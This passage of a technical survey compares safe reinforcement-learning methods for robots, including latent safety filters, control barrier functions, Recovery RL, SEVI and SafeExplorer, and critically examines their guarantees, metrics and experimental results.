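LS³ learned each task within 250 attempts. SACfD eventually reached similar rewards, so LS³'s main advantage is that it fails less while learning. The safe set mattered most in the pushing task, where removing it cut the success rate by almost half. A misplaced block can spoil the rest of the attempt, as a dropped block did in SAVED's pick-and-place task.

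Replacing the recursive target with simple labels made little difference on navigation, but slowed learning considerably on reaching and hurt performance on pushing. Wilcox and colleagues also varied the planning horizon on pushing and found that three steps worked best. With a horizon of one step, the agent learned quickly but then stopped improving because it could hardly leave the safe set. With a long horizon, it strayed too far, and the model's errors made its plans worse.

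### Do the baselines violate less because they succeed less?

On the pushing task, LS³ violated the constraint about three times as often as SACfD. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that SACfD violates it less because it succeeds less often and so spends less time near the dangerous states.

This is not the whole explanation, because LS³ also has about twice as many violations per success as plain SACfD (0.107/0.648 = 0.165 versus 0.033/0.425 = 0.078). SACfD with a recovery policy has 0.116 violations per success.

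Successes are a crude measure of exposure to danger. A calculation more favorable to LS³ assumes that SACfD was in danger only in the attempts that ended in a success or a violation. Of these attempts, which make up 45.8% of its total, 7.2% ended in a violation. LS³'s rate is still higher, at 10.7%, even if all of its attempts count as dangerous. The explanation could hold only if LS³ also spent longer near the edge in each attempt.

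A low success rate doesn't reliably mean fewer violations on the other tasks either. On reaching, SACfD succeeded less often than LS³ and violated the constraint more often. LS³'s settings probably account for some of its violations on pushing, since its planner allows a predicted violation probability of up to 20% at each step. When Wilcox and colleagues lowered this limit, violations generally became less frequent.

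### Routing a cable

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci robot held one end of a red cable and had to guide it to a target without letting the cable or the arm touch an obstacle. The robot had to predict how the rest of the cable would bend, which would be hard to describe with a few hand-picked coordinates. Wilcox and colleagues provided 420 successful demonstrations and 150 random trajectories. To simplify the images, they gave every method a mask that showed only the cable.

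In three training runs, LS³ soon completed the task faster than the demonstrations. SACfD failed to learn the task with or without a recovery policy, and both versions violated the constraint more often than LS³. Three runs are again too few to estimate rates precisely. LS³ also learned from many demonstrations, so it was less data-efficient than the number of attempts suggests. With few demonstrations, the safe set can collapse, as a later section explains.

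### Safety as the ability to avoid failure

In LS³, a state counts as safe if an earlier attempt finished the task from there. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead defines a state as unsafe if the robot will fail from there no matter what it does. This definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that normally requires known dynamics and a state described by only a few coordinates.

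The method starts from a margin function ℓ, which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. It then computes a safety value

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a)}.

Let ℓ be −1 after a crash and 1 before it. The speeding car from the first section has ℓ = 1, but every action leads to a crash, so V = −1. A robot in an empty corner can stay there without crashing, so V = 1, even if nobody has completed the task from that corner. LS³ would leave both states out of its safe set.

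To apply this to images, Nakamura and colleagues train a world model consisting of an encoder and a latent dynamics model. They also train a classifier on images labelled as failures or not, and use its output as ℓ. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns V and a safety policy entirely inside the world model. While the robot is working, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V for the predicted state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step.

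A simulated car made it possible to compare the image-based safety policy with the exact solution. Trained on 2,000 random trajectories, the policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult but safe starts, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the car's true position and heading. In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block without knocking over its two neighbours. The filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% in 50 trials.

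A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The training data were 1,000 random trajectories, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, with failures labelled by hand. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills with some stiffer bags holding different sweets, which suggests that it handles changes in a bag's appearance better than changes in how the bag moves.

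If the algorithm found V exactly, the filter would be safe with respect to the world model and the failure classifier. Nakamura and colleagues make no formal claim about the real robot, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

### Past success or avoidable failure

LS³'s definition is based on attempts that reached the goal from about the same state, whereas V depends on the best available action. That action may never have been tried there, so V relies more on the model's predictions, which can make a state seem safer or more dangerous than it is. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car.

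V does not depend on the goal. The same filter protected a human operator and two automatic policies from spilling sweets. LS³, by contrast, would need a new safe set for each goal.

For an agent with only a task-completion reward, the most important difference is that LS³'s safe set guides exploration. It keeps the agent close to routes that have worked, which makes exploration both safer and more productive. A filter based on V allows a robot to stand still forever, so it does not help the agent find the goal. Studies of these filters start with a person, a planner or a trained policy that can already attempt the task. A reachability filter could perhaps replace LS³'s constraint classifier, but it could not replace the guidance from the safe set. None of the experiments with the newer methods described here includes LS³ as a baseline, so there is no direct measurement of which definition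 leads to fewer failures.

### When the world model is wrong

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data in which a car never drove into a certain obstacle. When they simulated driving the car into it, the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car crash.

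UNISafe trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the predicted state as a failure, so the safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

UNISafe sets the threshold using conformal prediction. Suppose there are 99 calibration trajectories, each with a score for how uncertain its predictions are, and the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

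UNISafe guarantees that, with a chosen probability, at least a chosen fraction of the steps in a new trajectory will fall below the threshold. This holds only for trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, so it limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how often UNISafe fails to flag dangerous unfamiliar ones.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. With 3,000 training trajectories and 1,000 test starts, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1% for the earlier filter. Seo and colleagues also trained UNISafe for Jenga on a real robot arm, using 720 trajectories, of which 90 were failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than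 the earlier filter.

As with SAVED's ensemble, the networks' disagreement is useful only if it occurs when they are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. UNISafe's networks still agreed with each other, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. The filter then uses the lowest V among all latent states within a certain radius of the next prediction. The radius grows when recent prediction errors have been large, so the filter has to observe an error before it can respond. For tests with a real arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, they trained the method on 500 trajectories, 150 of them failures. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one.

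The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. It requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, and the filter can break this condition by adding recovery actions that the calibration data lack. The bound is also loose. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps of a 100-step attempt.

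### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The filters above either allow an action or replace it with one from the safety policy, which ignores the task. The robot may therefore stay safe but never finish. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, look for the smallest sufficient correction instead. Their filter, LatentCBF, picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

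V(next state) ≥ α · V(current state).

With α = 0.9, V can fall from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, so it can approach zero but not cross it. V is called a control barrier function if this limit can be met from every safe state.

The filter needs a V that changes gradually so that it can distinguish slightly risky actions from very risky ones. A classifier's output is nearly the same for all safe states and then jumps at the boundary of failure, so LatentCBF penalises steep changes in ℓ during training. A theorem shows that V can be at most a constant factor steeper than ℓ, provided the state and dynamics are known exactly and the dynamics do not magnify small differences too strongly, so under these conditions a smooth ℓ is enough to make V smooth. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also conclude that a smooth ℓ is necessary. An upper bound can't prove this, but their experiments suggest that a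 smooth ℓ helps a great deal.

They tested this on the bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the robot lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled sweets in the rest. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so the success rate did not improve. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. When LatentCBF was trained without the penalty on steepness, its success rate was 38%, the same as with no filter.

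LatentCBF needs the same kind of labelled dataset as the earlier filter. It also needs a task policy, which generates half of the simulated experience used to learn V, so that V is trained on the actions the filter will have to evaluate. LatentCBF has no formal guarantee, and 60 trials without a spill are still compatible with a true spill rate of about 5%.

### Planning with calibrated errors

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee. Its planner accounts for prediction errors over a whole plan. The method first measures the latent dynamics model's errors on held-out data, then uses them to construct an ellipsoid for each state and action. Conformal prediction scales the ellipsoid so that it contains the next error with high probability. To keep the total failure probability of a T-step plan within δ, the method limits each step's failure probability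 to δ/T. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, this requires at least 399 calibration transitions.

The planner then adds up the possible errors along the plan to get a tube around the predicted path. It also designs feedback that pulls the robot back towards the path, since otherwise the tube would soon become too wide. It looks for plans whose whole tube avoids the states that a classifier labels as forbidden.

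The theorem states that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, under these conditions:

- At every step, the score of the new prediction error is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The errors that the planner allows for include the full calibrated ellipsoids at the states the robot actually visits.
- The feedback keeps the robot within the tube for every error that the planner allows for.

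The first condition is difficult to meet because the calibration data come from randomised attempts, while the robot's actions come from an optimiser, which may tend to select actions that turn out worse than the model predicts. Nath and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by varying the starts and goals and keeping the tube within the region the calibration data cover. The theorem concerns latent states, so avoiding a real obstacle also depends on the classifier, which they calibrate separately. The theorem also covers only T steps, and the planning problem does not require, as SAVED does, that a plan end where the robot has a known way to continue.

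Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with about 35 combinations of start and goal. When a robot had to carry a cube without lifting it above 9 cm, the planner reached the goal safely in 94% of trials. The same planner without the error bounds succeeded in 28%, and a latent reachability filter in none. On a task with a rope held by two arms, the success rates were 89%, 61% and 37% respectively. On a reaching task, the planner with error bounds and the reachability filter both succeeded every time. The experiment on real arms used the planner without safety constraints, so it did not test the safety guarantee.

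The method learns its dynamics from recorded transitions and its constraints from labelled images. A simulator rendered these images, so the robot didn't have to fail during data collection, but the simulator must be able to show those failures. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

### Information missing from the latent space

All of these methods depend on the encoder keeping the information that matters for safety, but sometimes the image itself lacks it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that cannot tell from colour images whether a pan is overheating. In other cases the robot can see a failure, such as a spill, but cannot predict it because it cannot see whether an opaque bottle is full.

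An encoder can also drop something plainly visible in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated 3,000 episodes of a ball rolling through a maze with one randomly placed block, and trained a world model on 1,600 of them. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and led to a collision in the other. A filter on the world model's latent space produced the same output for both scenes in every pair, and the latent space contained almost no trace of the block.

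The filter still met its conformal guarantee. Mootz and colleagues set its threshold to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8%. But most of the dangerous actions led to a wall, a danger the filter could infer from the ball's position and speed. It accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. The guarantee is an average over all dangers, so the failure rate for one of them can be much higher.

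Training the world model on the safety labels as well helped only a little. A separate encoder trained on the labels alone worked much better. Its filter accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block and refused 16% of safe actions, down from 30%. With this filter, a planner controlling the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter. It reached only 39% when the filter used the original latent space.

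The result does not carry over directly to LS³, because LS³'s encoder learns to reconstruct images, whereas this world model learned to predict latent states. But LS³ also trains its encoder without safety labels and bases every other component on it. If the encoder omits an obstacle from the latent state, neither the constraint classifier nor the safe-set classifier can recover it.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out when a proof of safety in the latent space also holds for the real system, in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. Mootz and colleagues summarise the condition for a barrier function as a safety margin proportional to the largest error of the latent dynamics over the relevant states. A designer can calculate that error for a simulated cart or a pair of vehicles. For a cable seen through a camera, however, the true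 state is unknown, and recorded data give only a lower bound on the largest error.

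## Recovery policies that take over when risk is high

SAVED and LS³ keep a robot safe by planning, so they need a dynamics model and must search for a new plan at every step. Recovery RL instead trains a network to estimate how likely a proposed action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action. The task policy optimises only the task reward and can be trained with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

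This can fail if the network misses a danger or if the recovery policy cannot avert one the network has detected. Both happened in the Recovery RL experiments. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tried to detect more of the dangers. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied how interventions affect the task policy's learning, including when recovery often fails.

### Recorded violations and the risk critic

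Before training starts, the user supplies recordings of constraint violations. For the navigation tasks in Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with blocks, they used a simple controller to move the gripper towards the target block and added random noise near the block so that something would probably topple. These violations really happen, but a person can supervise them and choose where they occur.

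The recordings train a risk critic. Its output Q(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its combination of task and recovery policies. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c(s) is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the risk discount, between 0 and 1. A violation ends the episode, so the second term disappears and a violating state scores 1. In any other state, the score is γ times the expected score at the next step. Training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side, so a recorded collision first raises the score of the action just before it, then the scores of earlier actions. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate.

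In one of the navigation tasks, the risk discount was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. An action certain to cause a violation at the next step scores 0.8, and one certain to cause a violation two steps ahead scores 0.64. For a violation five steps ahead, the score is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, which triggers recovery. For one six steps ahead, it is 0.262, which does not.

A violation is "certain" here if the agent would hit the obstacle even with its recovery policy available. Most scores reflect uncertain violations, and the critic combines probability and delay in a single number, so an action with a 33% chance of a violation at the next step also scores 0.262. With these settings, the robot executes any action whose chance of an immediate violation is at most 37.5%, provided there is no later danger.

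On the real robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a risk discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. Recovery again starts five steps before a certain violation, because 0.55⁵ is just above 0.05. But the highest acceptable chance of an immediate violation is now only 9%. A user therefore has to consider the discount and the threshold together, and neither sets the probability of a violation during a whole attempt.

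A risk discount of 1 would make the score a plain probability. However, when Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic for the navigation tasks, they found that too high a discount raised the scores almost everywhere, making safe states hard to tell from unsafe ones.

### How control changes hands

At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's action instead. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that scores low enough. Because the critic scores actions as well as states, the robot can reject a dangerous action before reaching a dangerous state.

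SQRL, an earlier method with the same kind of critic, resamples actions from the task policy until one has a low enough risk score. This works if the task policy sometimes produces a safe action. A task policy that has learned to drive at full speed towards a gap may almost never brake, whereas a recovery policy can learn to brake because it is trained only to minimise the risk score.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action directly. The model-based version searches for a short sequence of actions with the lowest total risk score, using PETS or, if the input is an image, a latent dynamics model. Neither version checks whether the recovery action itself scores below the threshold, and the robot executes it regardless because it has no third option.

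The critic, the recovery policy and the task policy all keep learning during training, which affects which states count as low-risk. When a car approaches a wall, the risk score is low if the recovery policy brakes well, because the combined policy will probably avoid the wall, and high if it brakes badly. A better recovery policy therefore lets the task policy go closer to the wall. The safety value V in the previous section does not depend on the robot's current skill in this way.

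### A larger region, but no route to the goal

Unlike SAVED's safe set, Recovery RL's low-risk region can cover most of the workspace before the robot first completes the task, so the agent has much more freedom to look for a better route. Recovery RL's critic also learns the constraints from labelled experience, so the method doesn't need a test for whether predicted states violate them.

However, like a reachability filter, the critic doesn't guide the agent towards the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues provided that guidance through rewards and demonstrations. In the navigation tasks where the agent knew its position, the reward was the negative distance to the goal. In the block tasks, the reward was −1 per step until the robot had lifted the block, and they pretrained the task policy's value function for every method on 1,000 transitions from task demonstrations.

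### Recording the proposed action

Suppose there is a wall to the robot's right. The task policy proposes moving right, the critic scores the risk above the threshold, and the recovery policy moves the robot left instead. The algorithm could record either the proposed action or the executed one.

Recovery RL stores the executed action, "left", in the data for the critic and the recovery policy. In the data for the task policy, it stores the proposed action, "right", together with the state that followed. The task policy is therefore trained as if proposing "right" next to this wall makes the robot go left.

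This relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of the environment. A driver whose car brakes automatically near a wall learns that pressing the accelerator there doesn't help. If the data contained only the executed action, the task policy would learn the result of "left" but not of "right", and might keep proposing "right". In an ablation on one of the block tasks, Recovery RL rarely succeeded without relabelling.

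The filtered environment changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn. An action that triggers recovery now may later be allowed, so old records can become wrong. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the usual theory for a fixed environment applies only if the filter stays fixed after pretraining, and they prove no guarantee for the full algorithm. The task policy also receives no penalty for triggering recovery, so it could learn to do so if the recovery policy happened to push the robot towards the goal.

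### Six simulated domains and a surgical robot

Three of the six simulated domains were navigation tasks in which the agent knew its position. Two of these had obstacles, and the third was a maze. The fourth domain was a shorter maze that the agent saw only through images. In the last two, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any of them, and in one of these another arm moved back and forth through the workspace.

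Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods, including SQRL, a fixed penalty and an automatically adjusted penalty. They trained each method ten times per domain, using soft actor-critic for the task. Four of the five safe methods also received Recovery RL's pretrained risk critic, so those comparisons mainly test how each algorithm uses the critic's scores. The fifth, the fixed penalty, used no recorded violations, and its best penalty size ranged from 20 to 3,000 depending on the domain.

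The main measure was

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1).

By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. With model-free recovery, it still did well on navigation but not nearly as well on the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

In the physical task, a da Vinci arm had to move to within 2 mm of a target without touching red plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. The comparison included only two alternatives, the unconstrained agent and the adjustable penalty, with three runs each.

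### What the ratio hides

A ratio doesn't show how much an agent achieved. An agent with one success and no violations scores 2, as does an agent with 999 successes and 499 violations. Few users would consider the two equally good, though they would disagree about which is better.

The ratio is also very sensitive when violations are rare. After 199 successes without a violation it is 200, and a single collision cuts it to 100. A 20-fold advantage may therefore come from a small number of collisions. The separate counts of successes and violations are more informative. Recovery RL had a similar or higher number of successes than the next best method in every domain except the block task with the moving arm. It was among the methods with the fewest violations in all domains. On the other block task, the version with model-based recovery had the most successes and the fewest violations.

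The ratio and these counts exclude the violations recorded before training. For the first navigation task, the recordings contained 455 violating states, while the agent hardly ever violated a constraint during training. The physical task used 6,000 recorded transitions, 649 of them with violating states. Touching a plastic obstacle gently 649 times may be acceptable, but collecting such data would be much harder to justify for a robot handling glass.

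Recovery RL may work with fewer than 20,000 recorded transitions. On the block task without the moving arm, it performed well with 1,000, and its performance fell substantially only with fewer. The full set contained 363 violating states, so a set of 1,000 with the same proportion would have about 18. Skipping pretraining made performance much worse, whereas stopping all updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did far less harm. These ablations cover only one task, and the number of examples needed probably depends on how many different ways there are to fail.

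### Predicted but not averted

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The ranges below cover the model-free and model-based versions.

| Domain | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|
| Extracting a block | 95–98% |
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Maze seen through images | 58–72% |
| Extracting a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
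| Real robot, model-free recovery only | 0% |

In most of the domains, when the robot violated the constraint, the critic had usually detected the danger. Either the recovery policy chose poor actions or the warning came too late for any action to help. The table lists both cases as recovery failures. On the real robot, however, the critic had missed the danger every time.

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the simulated result encouraging because a robot that detects danger could ask a human supervisor to take over. This would work only if the supervisor had enough warning. At ten decisions per second, five steps last half a second, which is too short for a supervisor to take over unless they are already watching with a hand on the controls.

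The percentages don't measure how often recovery worked, because they include only attempts that ended in a violation. A recovery policy that prevented 990 collisions out of 1,000 and one that prevented none could both score 98%. In the comparison with LS³ described earlier, adding a recovery policy to a model-free agent made little difference to violations in the reaching task and increased them in the block-pushing task.

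### A second trigger for unfamiliar situations

A risk critic can output a low score for an action because its training data contained nothing similar. SEVI adds a second trigger for this case, so the recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is high or if there is too little evidence for the critic's prediction.

SAVED and UNISafe measure lack of evidence by comparing several networks. SEVI's critic makes the estimate in a single pass, using a technique called evidential regression. It first converts the risk target p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. It then treats this converted target as a noisy measurement whose mean and variance are both unknown. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers:

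- m, the best estimate of the mean, which the critic converts back into a risk between 0 and 1.
- ν, the strength of the evidence for that mean, which works roughly like a number of observations.
- α and β, which describe what the variance of the noise is likely to be.

The epistemic uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

The expected noise variance is β/(α − 1), so this formula resembles the usual rule that the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of measurements. If the expected noise variance is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.9 with ν = 1 and 0.09 with ν = 10. In SEVI's USB task the threshold was 0.45, so an action with ν = 1 would trigger recovery even if its predicted risk were low.

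The network has to learn ν without labels. Its loss combines a term for fitting the risk targets with a penalty of |error| × (2ν + α), which discourages strong evidence for wrong predictions. The loss applies only to recorded data, so nothing forces ν to be small elsewhere. To test the uncertainty estimates, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 trajectories in which a robot got stuck between two ports on a motherboard. On 50 new trajectories from the same region, uncertainty fell as the training data increased. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one kind of failure.

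### Recovery learned from human corrections

Recovery RL keeps training its recovery policy while the robot works. Shithil and Liu consider this undesirable on hardware because the policy would explore in situations where mistakes cause damage. Instead, they had a person use remote control to move the robot from near-failures back to safer positions. They used 150 of these corrective trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for the real one.

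The recovery policy learns from these recordings before training and stays fixed afterwards. Its reward is the negative of the predicted risk, and a behaviour-cloning term keeps its actions close to the human ones. Making the recordings takes more human effort than steering a robot into obstacles, but they show how to get out of dangerous situations as well as how to get into them.

The warning time is also longer than in Recovery RL. SEVI's risk discount is 0.99 and the USB task's risk threshold is 0.65, so a violation that is certain to happen can trigger recovery up to 42 steps ahead, or about four seconds at ten decisions per second. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds by how well they separated 50 successful attempts from 50 failed ones, so the thresholds are better understood as classifier cut-offs than as levels of risk a user has accepted. As an accepted level of risk, 0.65 would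 be very lenient, because with a discount this close to 1 the score is almost a plain probability.

SEVI stores the executed action in the task policy's data, whereas Recovery RL stores the proposed one. If the task policy proposes "right" and the robot goes left, SEVI's learner gets an accurate record of what going left does, but no result for going right. In Recovery RL's ablation, a similar choice nearly eliminated successes. SEVI may do better because its task policy starts with 50 successful demonstrations and its recovery policy imitates sensible human corrections. Shithil and Liu did not test SEVI with relabelling, which would store the proposed action instead, so the reason remains uncertain.

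### SEVI's results

In the first simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the bottom block still supported the top one. In the second, it had to carry a square nut to a peg and fit it on. In the real task, a Franka arm had to insert a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. The task policy learned with an existing pipeline for training on real robots. Each method had five training runs per simulated task and three sessions of three hours each on the real robot.

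The table gives the final policy's success rate and the average number of unsafe events over a whole training run.

| Method | Blocks: success | Blocks: unsafe | Nut: success | Nut: unsafe | USB: success | USB: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 67% | 270 | 52% | 450 | 71% | 56 |
| Ordinary risk critic | 75% | 220 | 61% | 358 | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 77% | 234 | 63% | 360 | 66% | 32 |
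| SEVI, both triggers | 81% | 154 | 67% | 310 | 83% | 15 |

Shithil and Liu report that SEVI reduces unsafe events by 13.4–57.1% relative to recovery-based safe reinforcement learning. The baseline combines the ordinary risk critic in the second row with SEVI's own recovery policy, whereas the original Recovery RL would have had a different recovery policy and relabelled data. The comparison is therefore a good test of the critic and the triggers, but it doesn't show how the two complete methods compare.

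With the risk trigger alone, SEVI performs about the same as the baseline, so nearly all of the improvement comes from adding the uncertainty trigger. But the uncertainty trigger is not enough by itself. In total across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone.

If everything else stays the same, a second trigger can only add interventions, so lowering the risk threshold might be a simpler way to get some of the benefit. SEVI's higher success rates are evidence that it didn't just keep the robot from attempting the task, but a comparison at equal intervention rates would settle whether the second trigger does better than a lower threshold.

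Shithil and Liu also tested how well the critics recognised unsafe attempts, without letting them intervene. After they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables in the USB task, SEVI raised false alarms in 9% of safe attempts and missed 43% of unsafe ones, compared with 35% and 49% for the ordinary critic. SEVI with only the risk trigger had a false-alarm rate of 36%. Adding a trigger cannot remove false alarms, so the two versions probably also used different thresholds in this test.

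An ensemble of five critics was less accurate than SEVI in the same conditions. It was also slower, taking about 8 milliseconds per decision compared with 2.6 for SEVI, though the difference hardly matters for a robot that has 100 milliseconds for each decision. Shithil and Liu did not use the ensemble to trigger recovery during training, so its effect on unsafe events is unknown.

The real robot still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, an average of one every 12 minutes. SEVI has no formal guarantee, and early in training the robot may switch repeatedly between the two policies when it is close to failure.

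### How interventions distort a policy gradient

Recovery RL and SEVI train the task policy with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learn from the current policy's own attempts. They make an action more probable if it led to a better result than expected. This update can go badly wrong if a recovery policy chose some of the actions.

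Suppose that in some state the recovery policy always takes over and moves left, while the task policy would have gone right with probability p = 0.9. The task policy's choice doesn't affect what happens, so the correct update to p in this state is zero.

Suppose the result is one unit better than expected, and the algorithm treats "left" as the task policy's own choice. The policy-gradient formula multiplies the result by the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to p. Since "left" has probability 1 − p, this derivative is −1/(1 − p) = −10. Every such intervention lowers p by an amount proportional to 10, even though p had no influence on the result. If the task policy's probability of going left were 0.001, the factor would be −1,000.

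SafeExplorer removes these terms. Its recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from an upright pose. The probability of a whole attempt is then a product of four parts: the probability of the start, the task policy's probabilities inside the upright region, the recovery policy's probabilities outside it, and the probabilities with which the world responds. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the second part depends on the task policy's parameters, so the others vanish when one differentiates, and the gradient of the expected return is

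E[(sum of ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps inside the region) × (total return)].

The return still includes everything that happens during recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this masked gradient is unbiased for the return of the combined policy. The masked gradient works even if the recovery policy is deterministic, whereas the usual correction, importance sampling, divides by the recovery policy's probability density, which a deterministic policy does not have.

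Daneshmand and colleagues tested the effect of the mask on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. The version with the mask earned an average reward of 4,641 and fell 1,436 times during training. When they removed only the mask, so that recovery actions entered the update as if the task policy had chosen them, the reward dropped to 193 and falls rose to 117,340.

### Does relabelling cause the same bias?

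Daneshmand and colleagues say that Recovery RL's relabelling is coherent for off-policy learning but biases an on-policy update. This is doubtful if the algorithm stores both the proposed action and its probability. In the example above, the task policy proposes "right" 90% of the time, with a factor of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and "left" 10% of the time, with a factor of −10. The average is

0.9 × 1.11 − 0.1 × 10 = 0,

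which is the correct update. Individual updates are noisy, and the mask replaces them with an exact zero. So relabelling should add variance rather than bias, at least before the approximations that PPO makes in any environment.

The masked gradient also applies to fewer cases than relabelling, because its proof requires that the state alone determines which policy is in control. In Recovery RL and SEVI, control also depends on the proposed action, so the robot may accept "left" and reject "right" in the same state. Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such triggers. Relabelling can handle them as long as the filter stays fixed.

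Masking also has a drawback, because the agent then learns nothing from the policy gradient about how to act outside the upright region. SafeExplorer adds an imitation term that makes the agent more likely to take the recovery policy's actions there, but only actions from interventions that brought the robot back into the region. It also uses the outcome of each intervention to calculate the value of the state where recovery started, and gradually enlarges the upright region during training.

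### When recovery itself fails

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated walking robots, with ten runs per method. The recovery policies were networks trained in advance to stand and stabilise the robot.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (moves in a plane) | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
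| Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

SafeExplorer fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than PPO during task training. Including the falls from training the recovery policy reduces these factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. Much of the danger therefore moves to recovery training, where it may be easier to control. Reusing the same recovery policy for many tasks would spread the falls from its training across them.

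The Ant's recovery policy was the weakest, probably because a penalty on large actions kept it from pushing hard enough. About 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% for HalfCheetah. At that rate, the chance of at least one fall in ten independent interventions is about 60%. A task policy that relies on the recovery policy will therefore fall often, however good the trigger is.

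Daneshmand and colleagues also added a version of Recovery RL's relabelling to PPO, using the same trigger and recovery policy as SafeExplorer. With this version, the Ant fell 51,987 times, more than under PPO without recovery, and learned almost nothing. The version lacks Recovery RL's learned critic and off-policy training, so the result doesn't establish how well the original method works, but it does show that adding a recovery policy can increase the number of falls.

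SafeExplorer avoided this outcome on the Ant mainly through selective imitation. Removing the imitation term increased the agent's falls from 866 to 35,481 and cut its average reward from 2,698 to 174. The agent also became less dependent on recovery. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched recovery off after training in a separate set of runs, SafeExplorer's policy still earned 3,124, ten times as much as PPO's. On Go1, the agent still needed recovery in about 5% of steps, and switching it off reduced the reward by around 11%.

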